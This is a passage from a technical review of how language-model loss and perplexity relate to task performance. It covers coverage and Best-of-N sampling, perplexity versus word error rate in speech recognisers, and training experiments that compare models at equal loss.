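$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses, drawn from the data, to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. Lower values are better. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.05, the model gives 5% of the responses at most one hundredth of their true probability.

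Taking logarithms connects the coverage profile to the loss. The log density ratio of a response is $\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln Q(y \mid x)$, and its average over the data is the KL divergence for whole responses. The coverage profile is the tail of the same ratio, the share of cases in which it is at least $\ln N$. Two models can have the same average but very different tails if one is slightly off on every response and the other is nearly perfect on most but gives a few far too little probability.

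Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well Best-of-$N$ can work. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough to bring the success rate within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the success rate of the responses in the data. For example, if $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, about 600 samples bring it within 10 percentage points. They also prove that for any model and any $N$, there is some task on which Best-of-$N$ falls short of the data's success rate by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$.

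So does a low loss ensure good coverage? To some extent, because an average limits how heavy a tail can be:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

This holds for any $N$ above $e$ (about 2.72). The bound falls very slowly as $N$ grows. With a divergence of 2 nats per response, up to 34% of responses could be underrated by a factor of 1,000, and up to 16% by a factor of a million. Turned around, the inequality gives the number of samples that would suffice to come within $\varepsilon$ of the data's success rate, roughly

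$$N \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For 2 nats and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million samples.

The estimate becomes impractically large for long responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the divergences of the individual predictions add up. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000. The sampling budget for the longer response would be $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits. Careful training doesn't always prevent this growth. Chen and colleagues construct a family of simple models, with a single adjustable parameter, in which any method that picks a model after seeing $n$ examples can end up with a divergence of at least $H/(4n)$ for responses of $H$ tokens. The inequality is also nearly exact for some pairs of distributions,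 so the estimate isn't always too pessimistic. For example, if the data contain a certain response with probability $p$ and the model gives it probability $p/N$, coverage is about as bad as the divergence permits.

Yet repeated sampling does work on long responses, with far fewer samples than this. Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose we fit a Bernoulli model, which assigns fixed probabilities to two outcomes, to data made up of zeros and ones, where only 0.1% are ones. A training set of 100 examples will most likely contain no ones, so the best-fitting model gives them a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, because ones do occur, but it leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered. With several thousand examples, the estimated frequency of ones would very probably be at least half the true value, and even $\mathrm{Cov}_2$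 would be zero. Either way, the share of uncovered data shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the model class can represent the true distribution, the model that best fits the training data gains coverage faster than it lowers its divergence, and their bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on response length. Training for next-token prediction can therefore produce good coverage even when the loss on whole responses seems far too high. This result applies to the best-fitting model, which real training only approximates. Chen and colleagues also prove that one pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting a model step by step, can reintroduce the dependence on length. Rescaling the step sizes removes it.

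### When the divergence falls and coverage worsens

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues trained small Transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph is a series of layers, and a path has to go from a start node to a target node through one node in every layer. Some nodes are dead ends.

One experiment varied the number of layers between start and target from 8 to 24. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5% had a fork in half of their layers, and the correct branch followed a rule too hard to learn from the available examples. A model that guesses loses 1 bit at each fork, so the divergence on these graphs grows with their length. The measured KL divergence rose in proportion to the number of layers. The coverage profile reached the same level for all lengths because the hard graphs were always 5% of the data.

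Another experiment produced the reversal. Every graph had two layers with a choice of nodes, which made four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Telling the two kinds of graph apart required a calculation that the model couldn't learn during the experiment. The researchers first trained the model on a balanced mixture of these graphs and a third kind, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture.

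During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily. Coverage improved at first, then got worse as the model lost the ability to produce the rarer kind of path. Divergence and coverage predicted pass@$N$ about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling.

A simplified calculation makes the reason clear. Assume that the model always follows one of the two rules and has no idea which applies.

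| | Follows each rule half the time | Follows the common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Correct on one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ | 0 | 10% |
| Correct within eight attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The 90/10 split has the lowest possible divergence for a model that can't tell the graphs apart. It is much better than the even split if the model gets only one attempt, but worse if the model gets eight. So the optimisation worked correctly, but the lower loss it found was useful for a single attempt rather than for eight.

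The experiment used a skewed mixture and a distinction that the model could not learn in order to bring out this conflict. Real training data probably contain many such mixtures, but we can't infer from this result how large their combined effect is in a commercial language model.

### Measuring coverage in practice

Nobody can compute the coverage profile of an ordinary language model directly, because it depends on $P(y \mid x)$, the true probability of each response, which is unknown for human text. The KL divergence also depends on this probability, but comparing losses is enough to rank models by their divergence. The coverage profile has no such simple substitute. Distillation is an exception, because the small model learns to imitate a larger one whose probabilities are available.

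Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between candidate models to get around this. For each candidate and rival, they count the held-out responses to which the rival assigns at least $N$ times the candidate's probability. The winner is the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, this procedure chose better checkpoints for pass@$N$ than picking the lowest KL divergence did.

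The theory also assumes that the training data cover the task. If the data never contain a correct solution, a model that imitates them perfectly will not produce one. If a correct response has a 10% chance of appearing in the data, Chen and colleagues bound the resulting error at ten times the uncovered share, measured at a threshold ten times stricter. They also assume that prompts in training and in later use come from the same distribution. The measure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every wording as a separate response. A mathematics problem may have thousands of valid solutions with the same final answer, and finding any one of them is enough.

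For tasks with checkable answers, one can instead measure pass@$K$ with a large $K$. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of fine-tuning on example solutions, uses this measure to compare standard fine-tuning with three methods that stop training on examples the model already fits well. On a graph task with eight valid paths per graph, standard fine-tuning had the best cross-entropy and single-attempt accuracy, but all three alternatives had a substantially higher pass@8.

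Malladi and colleagues then applied one of the alternatives, TailSFT, to OLMo-3 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. TailSFT skips the examples on which the loss has fallen the most since the start of fine-tuning. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, it raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8% but lowered the success rate on a single attempt from 53.0% to 51.4%. On OMEGA-500, a mathematics test, it made no real difference to either measure. After reinforcement learning, the models fine-tuned with TailSFT were up to 3.9 percentage points more accurate on a single attempt than those given standard fine-tuning. They conclude that developers should judge an intermediate model by how well it supports the next stage of training. Measuring pass@$K$ for that purpose requires many samples per question and a way to mark each one, so it lacks perplexity's advantages of needing little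 compute and no labels.

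## Swapping language models inside speech recognisers

Speech researchers have compared perplexity with task performance since the early 1980s. Their experiments isolate the effect of the language model unusually well, because in a traditional recogniser it is a separate part that they can replace without changing anything else.

### How the experiment works

A traditional recogniser adds its acoustic model's score for a sequence of words $W$ to the language model's, and outputs the sequence with the highest total:

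$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \big[\log p_{\text{acoustic}}(\text{audio} \mid W) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(W)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the language model counts, and researchers tune it on separate recordings. The recogniser cannot score every possible sequence, so it drops unpromising ones as it goes. In many experiments it runs once with a simple language model and saves the surviving candidates, either as a list or as a compact graph called a lattice. Each language model under study then rescores those candidates. This saves a lot of computation, but rescoring cannot recover a transcript that the first run dropped.

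Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes a simple example of this design, an experiment by Lee and Chen. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few using counts of word sequences in the training text. Replacing a trigram model, which looks at the previous two words, with a bigram model, which looks at only one, raised perplexity from 58 to 110 and the word error rate from 5.1% to 7.4%. The acoustic models and test recordings were the same, so the language model accounts for the whole difference in error rate.

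Without that control, perplexity is a poor predictor of error rate. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists typical results for standard speech tasks. Resource Management and the Air Travel Information Service both have error rates of about 4%, though their perplexities are 60 and 12. Conversational speech has a lower perplexity than the Wall Street Journal task (100–150 against 200–250) but twice the error rate (30% against 15%).

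### When the points fall on a line

In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) compared more than thirty varied language models. Perplexity predicted the word error rate very well for n-gram models trained on text from the same domain as the test speech, but less well for more complicated models.

One can roughly derive a straight-line relation between log perplexity and word error rate by starting with single words. Suppose the chance of getting a word wrong depends only on the probability $p$ that the language model gives it, and rises by a fixed amount each time $p$ falls by a given factor:

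$$\text{chance of error} = \alpha - \beta \ln p$$

The average of $-\ln p$ over the test words is the logarithm of perplexity, so averaging both sides gives

$$\text{WER} \approx \alpha + \beta \ln \text{PPL}$$

where WER is the word error rate and PPL the perplexity. This can hold only over a limited range, because a chance of error can't exceed 100% while $-\ln p$ has no upper limit. It also requires the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every language model.

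The argument fails at that second requirement. A recogniser has to choose between the correct word and its rivals, but perplexity doesn't depend on the probabilities of the rivals. Suppose a speaker says "ice" and the recording fits "eyes" equally well. Two language models both give "ice" a probability of 0.1, so their loss on the word is the same. If the first gives "eyes" a probability of 0.01, the recogniser gets the word right. If the second gives "eyes" 0.2, the recogniser gets it wrong. N-gram models built from similar text probably give the rivals similar probabilities, in which case the omission does little harm, but models of different kinds may not.

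Ueberla made a similar point earlier in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994). He wrote that perplexity does not reflect which words sound alike, and that there were published cases in which the model with the higher perplexity gave better recognition.

Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, deliberately built two models with the same perplexity. One was an ordinary trigram. The other was a mixture of small models, each trained on a single topic or style. They cut the mixture's training data to 42% so that both models had a perplexity of exactly 134.4. The word error rate was 37.9% with the trigram and 39.3% with the mixture. They then divided probabilities into 100 ranges and counted how often each model's probability for the correct word fell in each range. The two distributions were almost identical,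 so the probabilities of the correct words could not distinguish the models. The mixture's higher error rate had to come from the probabilities it gave to other words.

Training text from another domain is a common reason that perplexity fails to predict recognition accuracy. Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer (1997), in *Analyzing and Predicting Language Model Improvements*, added newspaper and broadcast-news text to the training data for recognising telephone conversations, and found that perplexity was a poor guide to whether recognition improved. They attributed this to words that sound alike and to search errors, in which the recogniser drops the right candidate too early. Text from other domains can still reduce both perplexity and word error rate. Weng, Stolcke and Sankar (1997), in *Hub4 Language Modeling Using Domain Interpolation and Data Clustering*, combined models of broadcast news,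 business news and telephone conversations, and reported a 20% reduction in perplexity and a 1.8% reduction in word error rate compared with a model of broadcast news alone.

### Attempts to count the wrong words

In the late 1990s several groups looked for a score that would account for rival words without running a recogniser. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tried two. One estimated the chance of error from a word's probability, using a curve fitted to data. The other simulated the recogniser. Both predicted errors better than perplexity, but the researchers concluded that neither was accurate enough to replace a real recognition test.

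Clarkson and Robinson tested several measures on 50 models. One was the rank of the correct word among the model's predictions. Another was the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words. A third combined the log probability of the correct word (weighted 90%) with the entropy (10%).

| Measure | Correlation with word error rate | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
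|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity | 0.966 | 0.840 |
| Mean log rank | 0.967 | 0.846 |
| Mean entropy | 0.799 | 0.602 |
| Log probability with 10% entropy | 0.971 | 0.868 |

(The table leaves out minus signs, which depend only on whether a high score is good or bad.)

A Kendall correlation of 0.840 means that perplexity put about 92% of pairs of models in the right order. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so perplexity got roughly 98 wrong, compared with 81 for the combined measure. This gain is modest, and the researchers chose the 10% weighting by trying several values on the same 50 models. Still, when they used the combined measure instead of perplexity to set the proportions in their mixture models, word error rates fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in all four tests.

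Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, reported a much larger improvement. They argued that developers need a score that is quick to compute, because using word error rate to choose the proportions in which to combine several models could take thousands of recognition runs. Their measure subtracts the log probability of the strongest competing word from that of the correct word, and caps the result at both ends because increasing an already large lead does not help recognition. Across 47 models in a simulated recogniser, the measure had a correlation of 0.82 with word accuracy, compared with −0.36 for perplexity. Across 11 mixtures of conversational and news text, the magnitudes of the correlations were 0.81 and 0.59 respectively.

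The comparison overstates the new measure's advantage, because Ito and colleagues chose the two caps in each experiment to give the highest correlation. The best values were very different (0.8 and −2.8 in the first experiment, 3.1 and −0.1 in the second), so a developer couldn't have known them in advance. The first experiment also varied the vocabulary and replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which may partly explain perplexity's poor results.

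Chelba's proposal brings the recogniser back in. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* appeared online in 2026 but seems to date from the early 2000s. It keeps the formula for perplexity and changes the probability inside it:

$$\text{AMS-PPL} = \exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \ln P_{\text{lattice}}(w_{k+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_k, \text{audio})\Big]$$

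This measure compares each correct word only with the alternatives in the lattice, weighted by how well they fit the sound. A language model that gives "eyes" a higher probability than "ice" would score worse whenever the two sound alike. Chelba reports no experiments. The measure also needs recordings, transcripts and a working recogniser, which are enough to measure the word error rate directly.

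### From a line to a power law

Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, argued that a drop in perplexity should produce a much smaller percentage drop in word errors. In earlier experiments with Stanley Chen, word error rate had been roughly proportional to entropy in bits, the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. Lowering perplexity by 10%, from 100 to 90, lowers entropy by only about 2%, from 6.64 to 6.49 bits, so errors would also fall by about 2%. Goodman's best model had a perplexity up to 50% below a standard trigram's, and a version of it without one of the techniques cut word errors by 8.9%. He admitted that his argument was not a strong one, since many researchers had found no correlation between perplexity and word error rate.

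Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*, fitted a different curve, which became the standard one:

$$\text{WER} = b \cdot \text{PPL}^{\,a}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln \text{WER} = \ln b + a \ln \text{PPL}$$

This is a power law, so it is a straight line with slope $a$ when both axes are logarithmic, and multiplying perplexity by $r$ multiplies errors by $r^a$. It is an empirical fit, and the error bound of Yang and colleagues does not explain it.

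The power law predicts a larger drop in errors than Goodman's for the same drop in perplexity. Irie (2020), in *Advancing Neural Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*, fitted it to 39 models on Quaero, an English speech task, and found a slope of 0.39. The models ranged from simple counts of word sequences to several kinds of neural network. With that slope, a 10% lower perplexity means about 4% fewer errors, close to the 5% given by an old rule of thumb. In one of Irie's comparisons, adding a neural network to a 4-gram model lowered perplexity from 132.7 to 98.4. The law predicts that the error rate would fall from 13.9% to 12.4%, and the measured rate was 12.5%. On dev-clean, the easier development set of the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, the slope was 0.40.

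Irie attached two conditions to the law. The recogniser's search must not discard the candidates that a better language model would choose, and the models must use comparable context. A model that uses earlier sentences as context may have a much lower perplexity without the reduction in errors that the law predicts.

He also checked the relation using only one language model, by grouping the words of a test by how predictable they were under the model. Less predictable words had more errors, with a slope of 0.20 on Quaero and 0.25 on a set of recorded talks. This confirms that predictable words are easier to recognise, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between models, because rare words may also be harder to hear.

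The slope depends on the recogniser and the recordings. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that Klakow and Peters found smaller values of $a$ in more difficult acoustic conditions. Results in their own paper fit this. They ran one recogniser with a small trigram model, then rescored its candidates with a larger 4-gram model:

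| Test speech | Errors with trigram | Errors with 4-gram | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier set | 4.7% | 3.3% | 30% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set | 12.2% | 8.7% | 29% |
| African American speakers, Rochester | 37.3% | 33.9% | 9% |
| African American speakers, Princeville | 61.9% | 59.4% | 4% |

The same swap removed nearly a third of the errors on audiobooks but very few on speech that the recogniser could barely transcribe. Acoustics may not be the only reason, because the 4-gram model's advantage in perplexity could also be smaller on conversation than on books.

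### Recognisers with a language model inside

Many recent recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network turns sound into text. Training on transcripts also teaches the network which word sequences are common, so it contains its own language model, which cannot be removed cleanly. Robertson and colleagues measured the effect by adding noise to recordings and comparing errors on predictable and unpredictable sentences. Predictability helped a large end-to-end network with no separate language model more than it helped a traditional recogniser with a trigram model.

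In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026), Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues examined whether the power law still holds in such systems. For English, they used LibriSpeech and Transformer language models with between 2 and 96 layers. For Spanish, they used spontaneous speech, including call-centre calls, and added older kinds of language model. For both languages, the recogniser used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that labels each short slice of sound and then merges the labels into text.

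A lower perplexity still went with fewer errors, but the slope was not constant. On dev-other, the harder LibriSpeech development set, they fitted one line below a perplexity of 50 and another above it. They split the Spanish results at 450. Since halving perplexity multiplies errors by $2^{-a}$, the slopes translate as follows:

| Test and range of perplexity | Slope $a$ | Fewer errors when perplexity halves |
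|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech dev-other, below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| LibriSpeech dev-other, above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Spanish, below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| Spanish, above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

Even the steepest of these slopes is well below Irie's 0.40. The unit of perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because Zeineldeen and colleagues calculated perplexity per token, with many words split into pieces, and converting to perplexity per word would lower 0.267 to roughly 0.24. At the Spanish slope, halving the errors would require dividing perplexity by more than three million, which no language model could do because perplexity can't go below 1.

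Zeineldeen and colleagues attribute the small Spanish slope to the amount of extra text. The LibriSpeech language models were trained on about 80 times as many words as the recogniser's transcripts contained, and the Spanish ones on only about 6 times as many, so the Spanish models had less to add to what the recogniser had already learned. That is plausible, but the Spanish recordings are also spontaneous speech, for which Klakow and Peters's finding would suggest a smaller slope anyway. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

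They got closer to the internal language model with another design, an attention-based encoder-decoder. This kind of recogniser writes its transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the sound and on the tokens before it. One can estimate what its internal language model contributes and subtract it from the score:

$$\log p_{\text{recogniser}}(W \mid \text{audio}) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(W) - \gamma \log p_{\text{internal}}(W)$$

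Without subtracting the internal model, the slope was about 0.20 for external models with perplexities below 100 and almost zero for those above. The internal model's perplexity was 110. An external model that predicts text worse than the internal one seems to add little, and improving it makes hardly any difference until it overtakes the internal one. Subtracting the internal model raised the slope below 100 to 0.29, which means each halving of perplexity reduced errors by 18% instead of 13%. The slope above 100 stayed flat, which doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since one might expect weaker external models to matter more once the internal one is removed. However, the subtraction relies on an estimate and may not remove all of the internal model's influence.

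Zeineldeen and colleagues also limited how much sound the CTC recogniser could use at once. With the full recording, their best language model cut the error rate from 5.00% to 3.88%, a 22% reduction. With windows of 0.3 seconds, it cut the rate from 40.83% to 18.05%, a 56% reduction. A window that short contains little more than a word, so the recogniser loses most of its chance to learn how words follow one another, and the external language model makes up for part of the loss. In Robertson and colleagues' results, high error rates went with small gains, but here the recordings were clear and the recogniser lacked context, which a language model can supply.

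### Changing perplexity without changing the transcript

Perplexity can also change a great deal while errors hardly move. Zeineldeen and colleagues took one Transformer language model and varied its temperature $T$, which sharpens all its predictions when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. They retuned the weight $\lambda$ each time. The results on dev-other were:

| Temperature | Perplexity | Word error rate |
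|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 135.1 | 3.81% |
| 0.7 | 51.2 | 3.79% |
| 0.85 | 37.9 | 3.81% |
| 1.0 | 34.1 | 3.75% |
| 1.2 | 35.9 | 3.71% |
| 1.5 | 49.2 | 3.86% |
| 2.0 | 100.2 | 3.87% |

Perplexity rose from 34 to 135, while the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. That spread of 0.16 percentage points is no larger than the errors attributed to imperfect search. According to the fitted line, a genuinely different language model with a perplexity of 135 would have given an error rate of about 4.8%.

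The way the recogniser calculates its score explains most of this. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score $z$, then turns these scores into probabilities. For two candidate tokens $v$ and $w$ that follow the same text, the difference in log probability at temperature $T$ is $(z_v - z_w)/T$, so multiplying the weight $\lambda$ by $T$ exactly cancels the effect of temperature. Some effect remains when the candidates have different preceding words, but it was evidently small. Perplexity has no such adjustable weight, so it reflects the full loss of calibration. The errors would probably have changed more if the researchers had kept $\lambda$ fixed.

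The choice of end-of-text marker matters in a similar way. Zeineldeen and colleagues also tried the base versions of Qwen2, a family of general-purpose language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had to predict where an utterance stops. Marking the end with a line break instead of Qwen2's usual marker lowered the smaller model's perplexity per word from 355.5 to 167.4 and the larger one's from 250.6 to 122.4, but their word error rates stayed at 4.42% and 4.29%.

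In a 20-word utterance, the smaller model's improvement adds up to about 16 nats, all from the last prediction, so the line break must have been millions of times as probable as the usual marker. Replacing the marker with a line break makes no difference to the transcript, presumably because every candidate ends once and so gets nearly the same penalty.

### What a recogniser asks of a general-purpose model

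The base Qwen2 models also had much higher perplexities than the Transformer trained on LibriSpeech's own text collection, which had a perplexity of 54.5 per word. Adding a Qwen2 model still cut the error rate from 5.02% with no external language model to between 4.29% and 4.42%, but the LibriSpeech Transformer cut it to 3.75%.

Fine-tuning on LibriSpeech text brought Qwen2's perplexity down to about the Transformer's level, but the recogniser's error rate stayed higher than with the Transformer while Qwen2 kept its own tokeniser. The recogniser and Qwen2 split words differently, so the recogniser could add Qwen2's scores only once every ten slices of sound. When the researchers gave Qwen2 the recogniser's tokeniser, the error rate was 3.76% with the smaller version and 3.65% with the larger one, the lowest in the comparison.

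On these figures, an unmodified Qwen2 is worse at ranking audiobook transcripts than a Transformer trained on one collection of text. The figures are a poor basis for choosing a model to answer questions or write code, because the experiment didn't test either. The recogniser supplies candidate transcripts that already fit the sound, and the language model only helps rank them. It doesn't have to recall facts that aren't in the recording, follow instructions or write a long answer in which an early mistake spoils the rest.

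The test text is also unusually close to the task, because researchers can compute perplexity on the correct transcripts, the words the recogniser is supposed to produce. Developers of general-purpose models usually compute perplexity on web pages or books but want to predict performance on examinations or programming. If perplexity predicts that performance poorly, the cause could be the mismatch in text, something perplexity doesn't measure, or both.

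Word error rate is an imperfect measure of what listeners need, since it counts a wrong ending and a wrong name as one error each. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined what improved when a neural language model rescored a recogniser's candidate transcripts. Every error measure improved overall, but spelling and grammar improved more than meaning. On spontaneous speech, with its hesitations and false starts, rescoring made the transcripts worse.

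## Training experiments: when equal loss means equal ability

In speech recognition, researchers can change the language model and hold the rest of the system fixed. A general-purpose model does the whole task itself, so researchers instead train models that differ in one respect, such as size, architecture or length of training, and compare their task results at the same loss. If models with equal loss also score equally, the loss reflects the full effect of that difference on ability, but if their scores differ, it reflects only part of the effect.

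Checkpoints saved during training make it easier to find models of different sizes with equal loss. A large model needs fewer tokens than a small one to reach a given loss, so researchers can match an early checkpoint of the large model with a late checkpoint of the small one.

### Models of different sizes on one curve

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison with OPT, a family of open models from Meta that share a tokeniser and training data. It tested checkpoints of models in six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests. Each prompt included two worked examples, and the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

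The curves of average accuracy against validation perplexity largely overlapped for the six model sizes, but they separated when accuracy was plotted against computation or the number of training tokens. Smaller models did better than larger ones for the same computation, except for the very smallest, while larger models did better for the same number of tokens. Models with the same perplexity therefore had similar accuracy, regardless of their size or how long they were trained.

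This result was not guaranteed, because models with equal perplexity can assign different probabilities to wrong options, as they did to rival words in speech recognition. Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of right and wrong options fell together for much of training, and accuracy improved when they began to diverge. In the OPT family, the gap between right and wrong options seems to have depended mostly on overall perplexity.

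The models still differed at equal perplexity. The researchers generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities from those of the smallest model, which favours tokens that the smallest model gives more probability. The text was grammatical but often made little sense, and larger models gave it higher perplexity. Results on single tasks also fluctuated much more than the average over all 74.

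Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of English and Chinese, using between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens for each. They tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics and professional examinations. On each test, scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for all three sizes. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and −0.874 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

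Loss falls and scores rise throughout a training run, so those correlations would be strong even if loss were a poor way to compare different models. The overlap between the curves for models of different sizes is better evidence. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion training tokens, and tested each at the end of its training. These results also fell largely on shared curves.

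Du and colleagues found the same pattern in published graphs for LLaMA, another family of models from Meta, with one exception. During roughly the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the published graphs may explain this, but they had no checkpoints to test it.

### The loss at which a task begins to improve

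On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. These were MMLU and C-Eval, which are examinations in English and Chinese, and GSM8K in both languages. Du and colleagues describe such a task with a threshold $\eta$:

$$\text{score above guessing} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

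where $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls. This offers an explanation for emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones. For a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^\alpha$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The loss then reaches $\eta$ at a particular size:

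$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Smaller models trained on the same amount of data would perform no better than chance, but they could still acquire the ability if more training brought their loss below the threshold.

Other researchers had argued that sudden improvements come from marking each answer as right or wrong. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, for which lower is better. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can reach 0.75 by becoming less confident in its guesses, without knowing any answers.

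Xia and colleagues found something similar in six BIG-Bench tasks, where accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of 2.08 nats). The two thresholds are close, but this may be a coincidence because the models had different tokenisers and validation texts. Accuracy on these tasks improved smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, which suggests a change in slope more than a jump.

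A threshold limits what a developer can predict from the loss. In Du and colleagues' experiment, two models with losses of 2.6 and 2.3 nats would differ on trivia questions but both score at chance on MMLU. A developer can find the threshold only by testing models that have crossed it.

### Three ways to get equal loss and unequal transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to produce models with the same loss that differed in how well they transferred to other tasks. They wanted the loss to be as low as possible, so that remaining prediction error could not explain the difference. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for human text, so they generated artificial text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute. Two were simple random processes (a probabilistic grammar and a hidden Markov model), and the third was an OPT model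 restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

The models filled in blanked-out tokens, as BERT does. A model that gives the right probabilities for every blank reaches the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats for the grammar.

The downstream tasks for the grammar were to identify hidden symbols from which it had built the sentence. To test a model, the researchers usually froze it and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations, a method known as linear probing. They found three ways to change the results while the loss stayed almost the same:

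- **Training past convergence.** The loss stopped falling, but accuracy on the downstream tasks kept rising.
- **Enlarging the model.** Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones improved accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on text from the grammar, 4.5 on text from the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on text from OPT.
- **Changing the algorithm.** The researchers added a training objective designed to spoil the representations for downstream use without raising the loss.

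The table below shows the third method's results for models with 235 million parameters trained on the grammar's text. The last row is a hypothetical model whose representations are just the correct probabilities.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

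The table of probabilities has a perfect loss and the worst results. This shows that a trained network can contain useful information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily than the probabilities. The loss can't measure this because it depends only on the model's output. The result is consistent with the guarantee that Saunshi and colleagues proved, which covers only tasks that a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities can solve.

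### The flatness account

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the flatness of the loss around the model's parameters. Suppose we add a small random amount to every parameter, with variance $s^2$. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so to a good approximation the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \epsilon)\big] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

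where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\epsilon$ for the random changes, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature in all directions. Two models can have the same loss while one sits in a narrow valley with a large trace and the other in a broad one with a small trace.

Training can move a model from a sharper minimum to a flatter one without lowering the loss. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model gets a nonzero gradient from each batch of examples, and its parameters keep moving. Liu and colleagues prove that at a minimum of the loss, the variance of these movements matches the curvature, so the movements are largest in the steepest directions. Over many steps, the parameters drift towards flatter regions without raising the loss. A large network can reproduce any smaller one by duplicating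 the smaller network's parts, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller network's.

The measurements were consistent with this. On a third task based on the grammar, standard training gave 55.7% accuracy and a trace of 8.0, while the spoiling objective gave 50.2% accuracy and a trace of 19.3. The trace also fell as models grew and as training continued after convergence.

Liu and colleagues prove a connection between flatness and performance on another task, but only for a very simple language of matching brackets. A model can predict a missing bracket by counting left and right brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the correct answers. Counting is the flatter solution, and it also works on strings the model has never seen, including ones whose brackets don't match.

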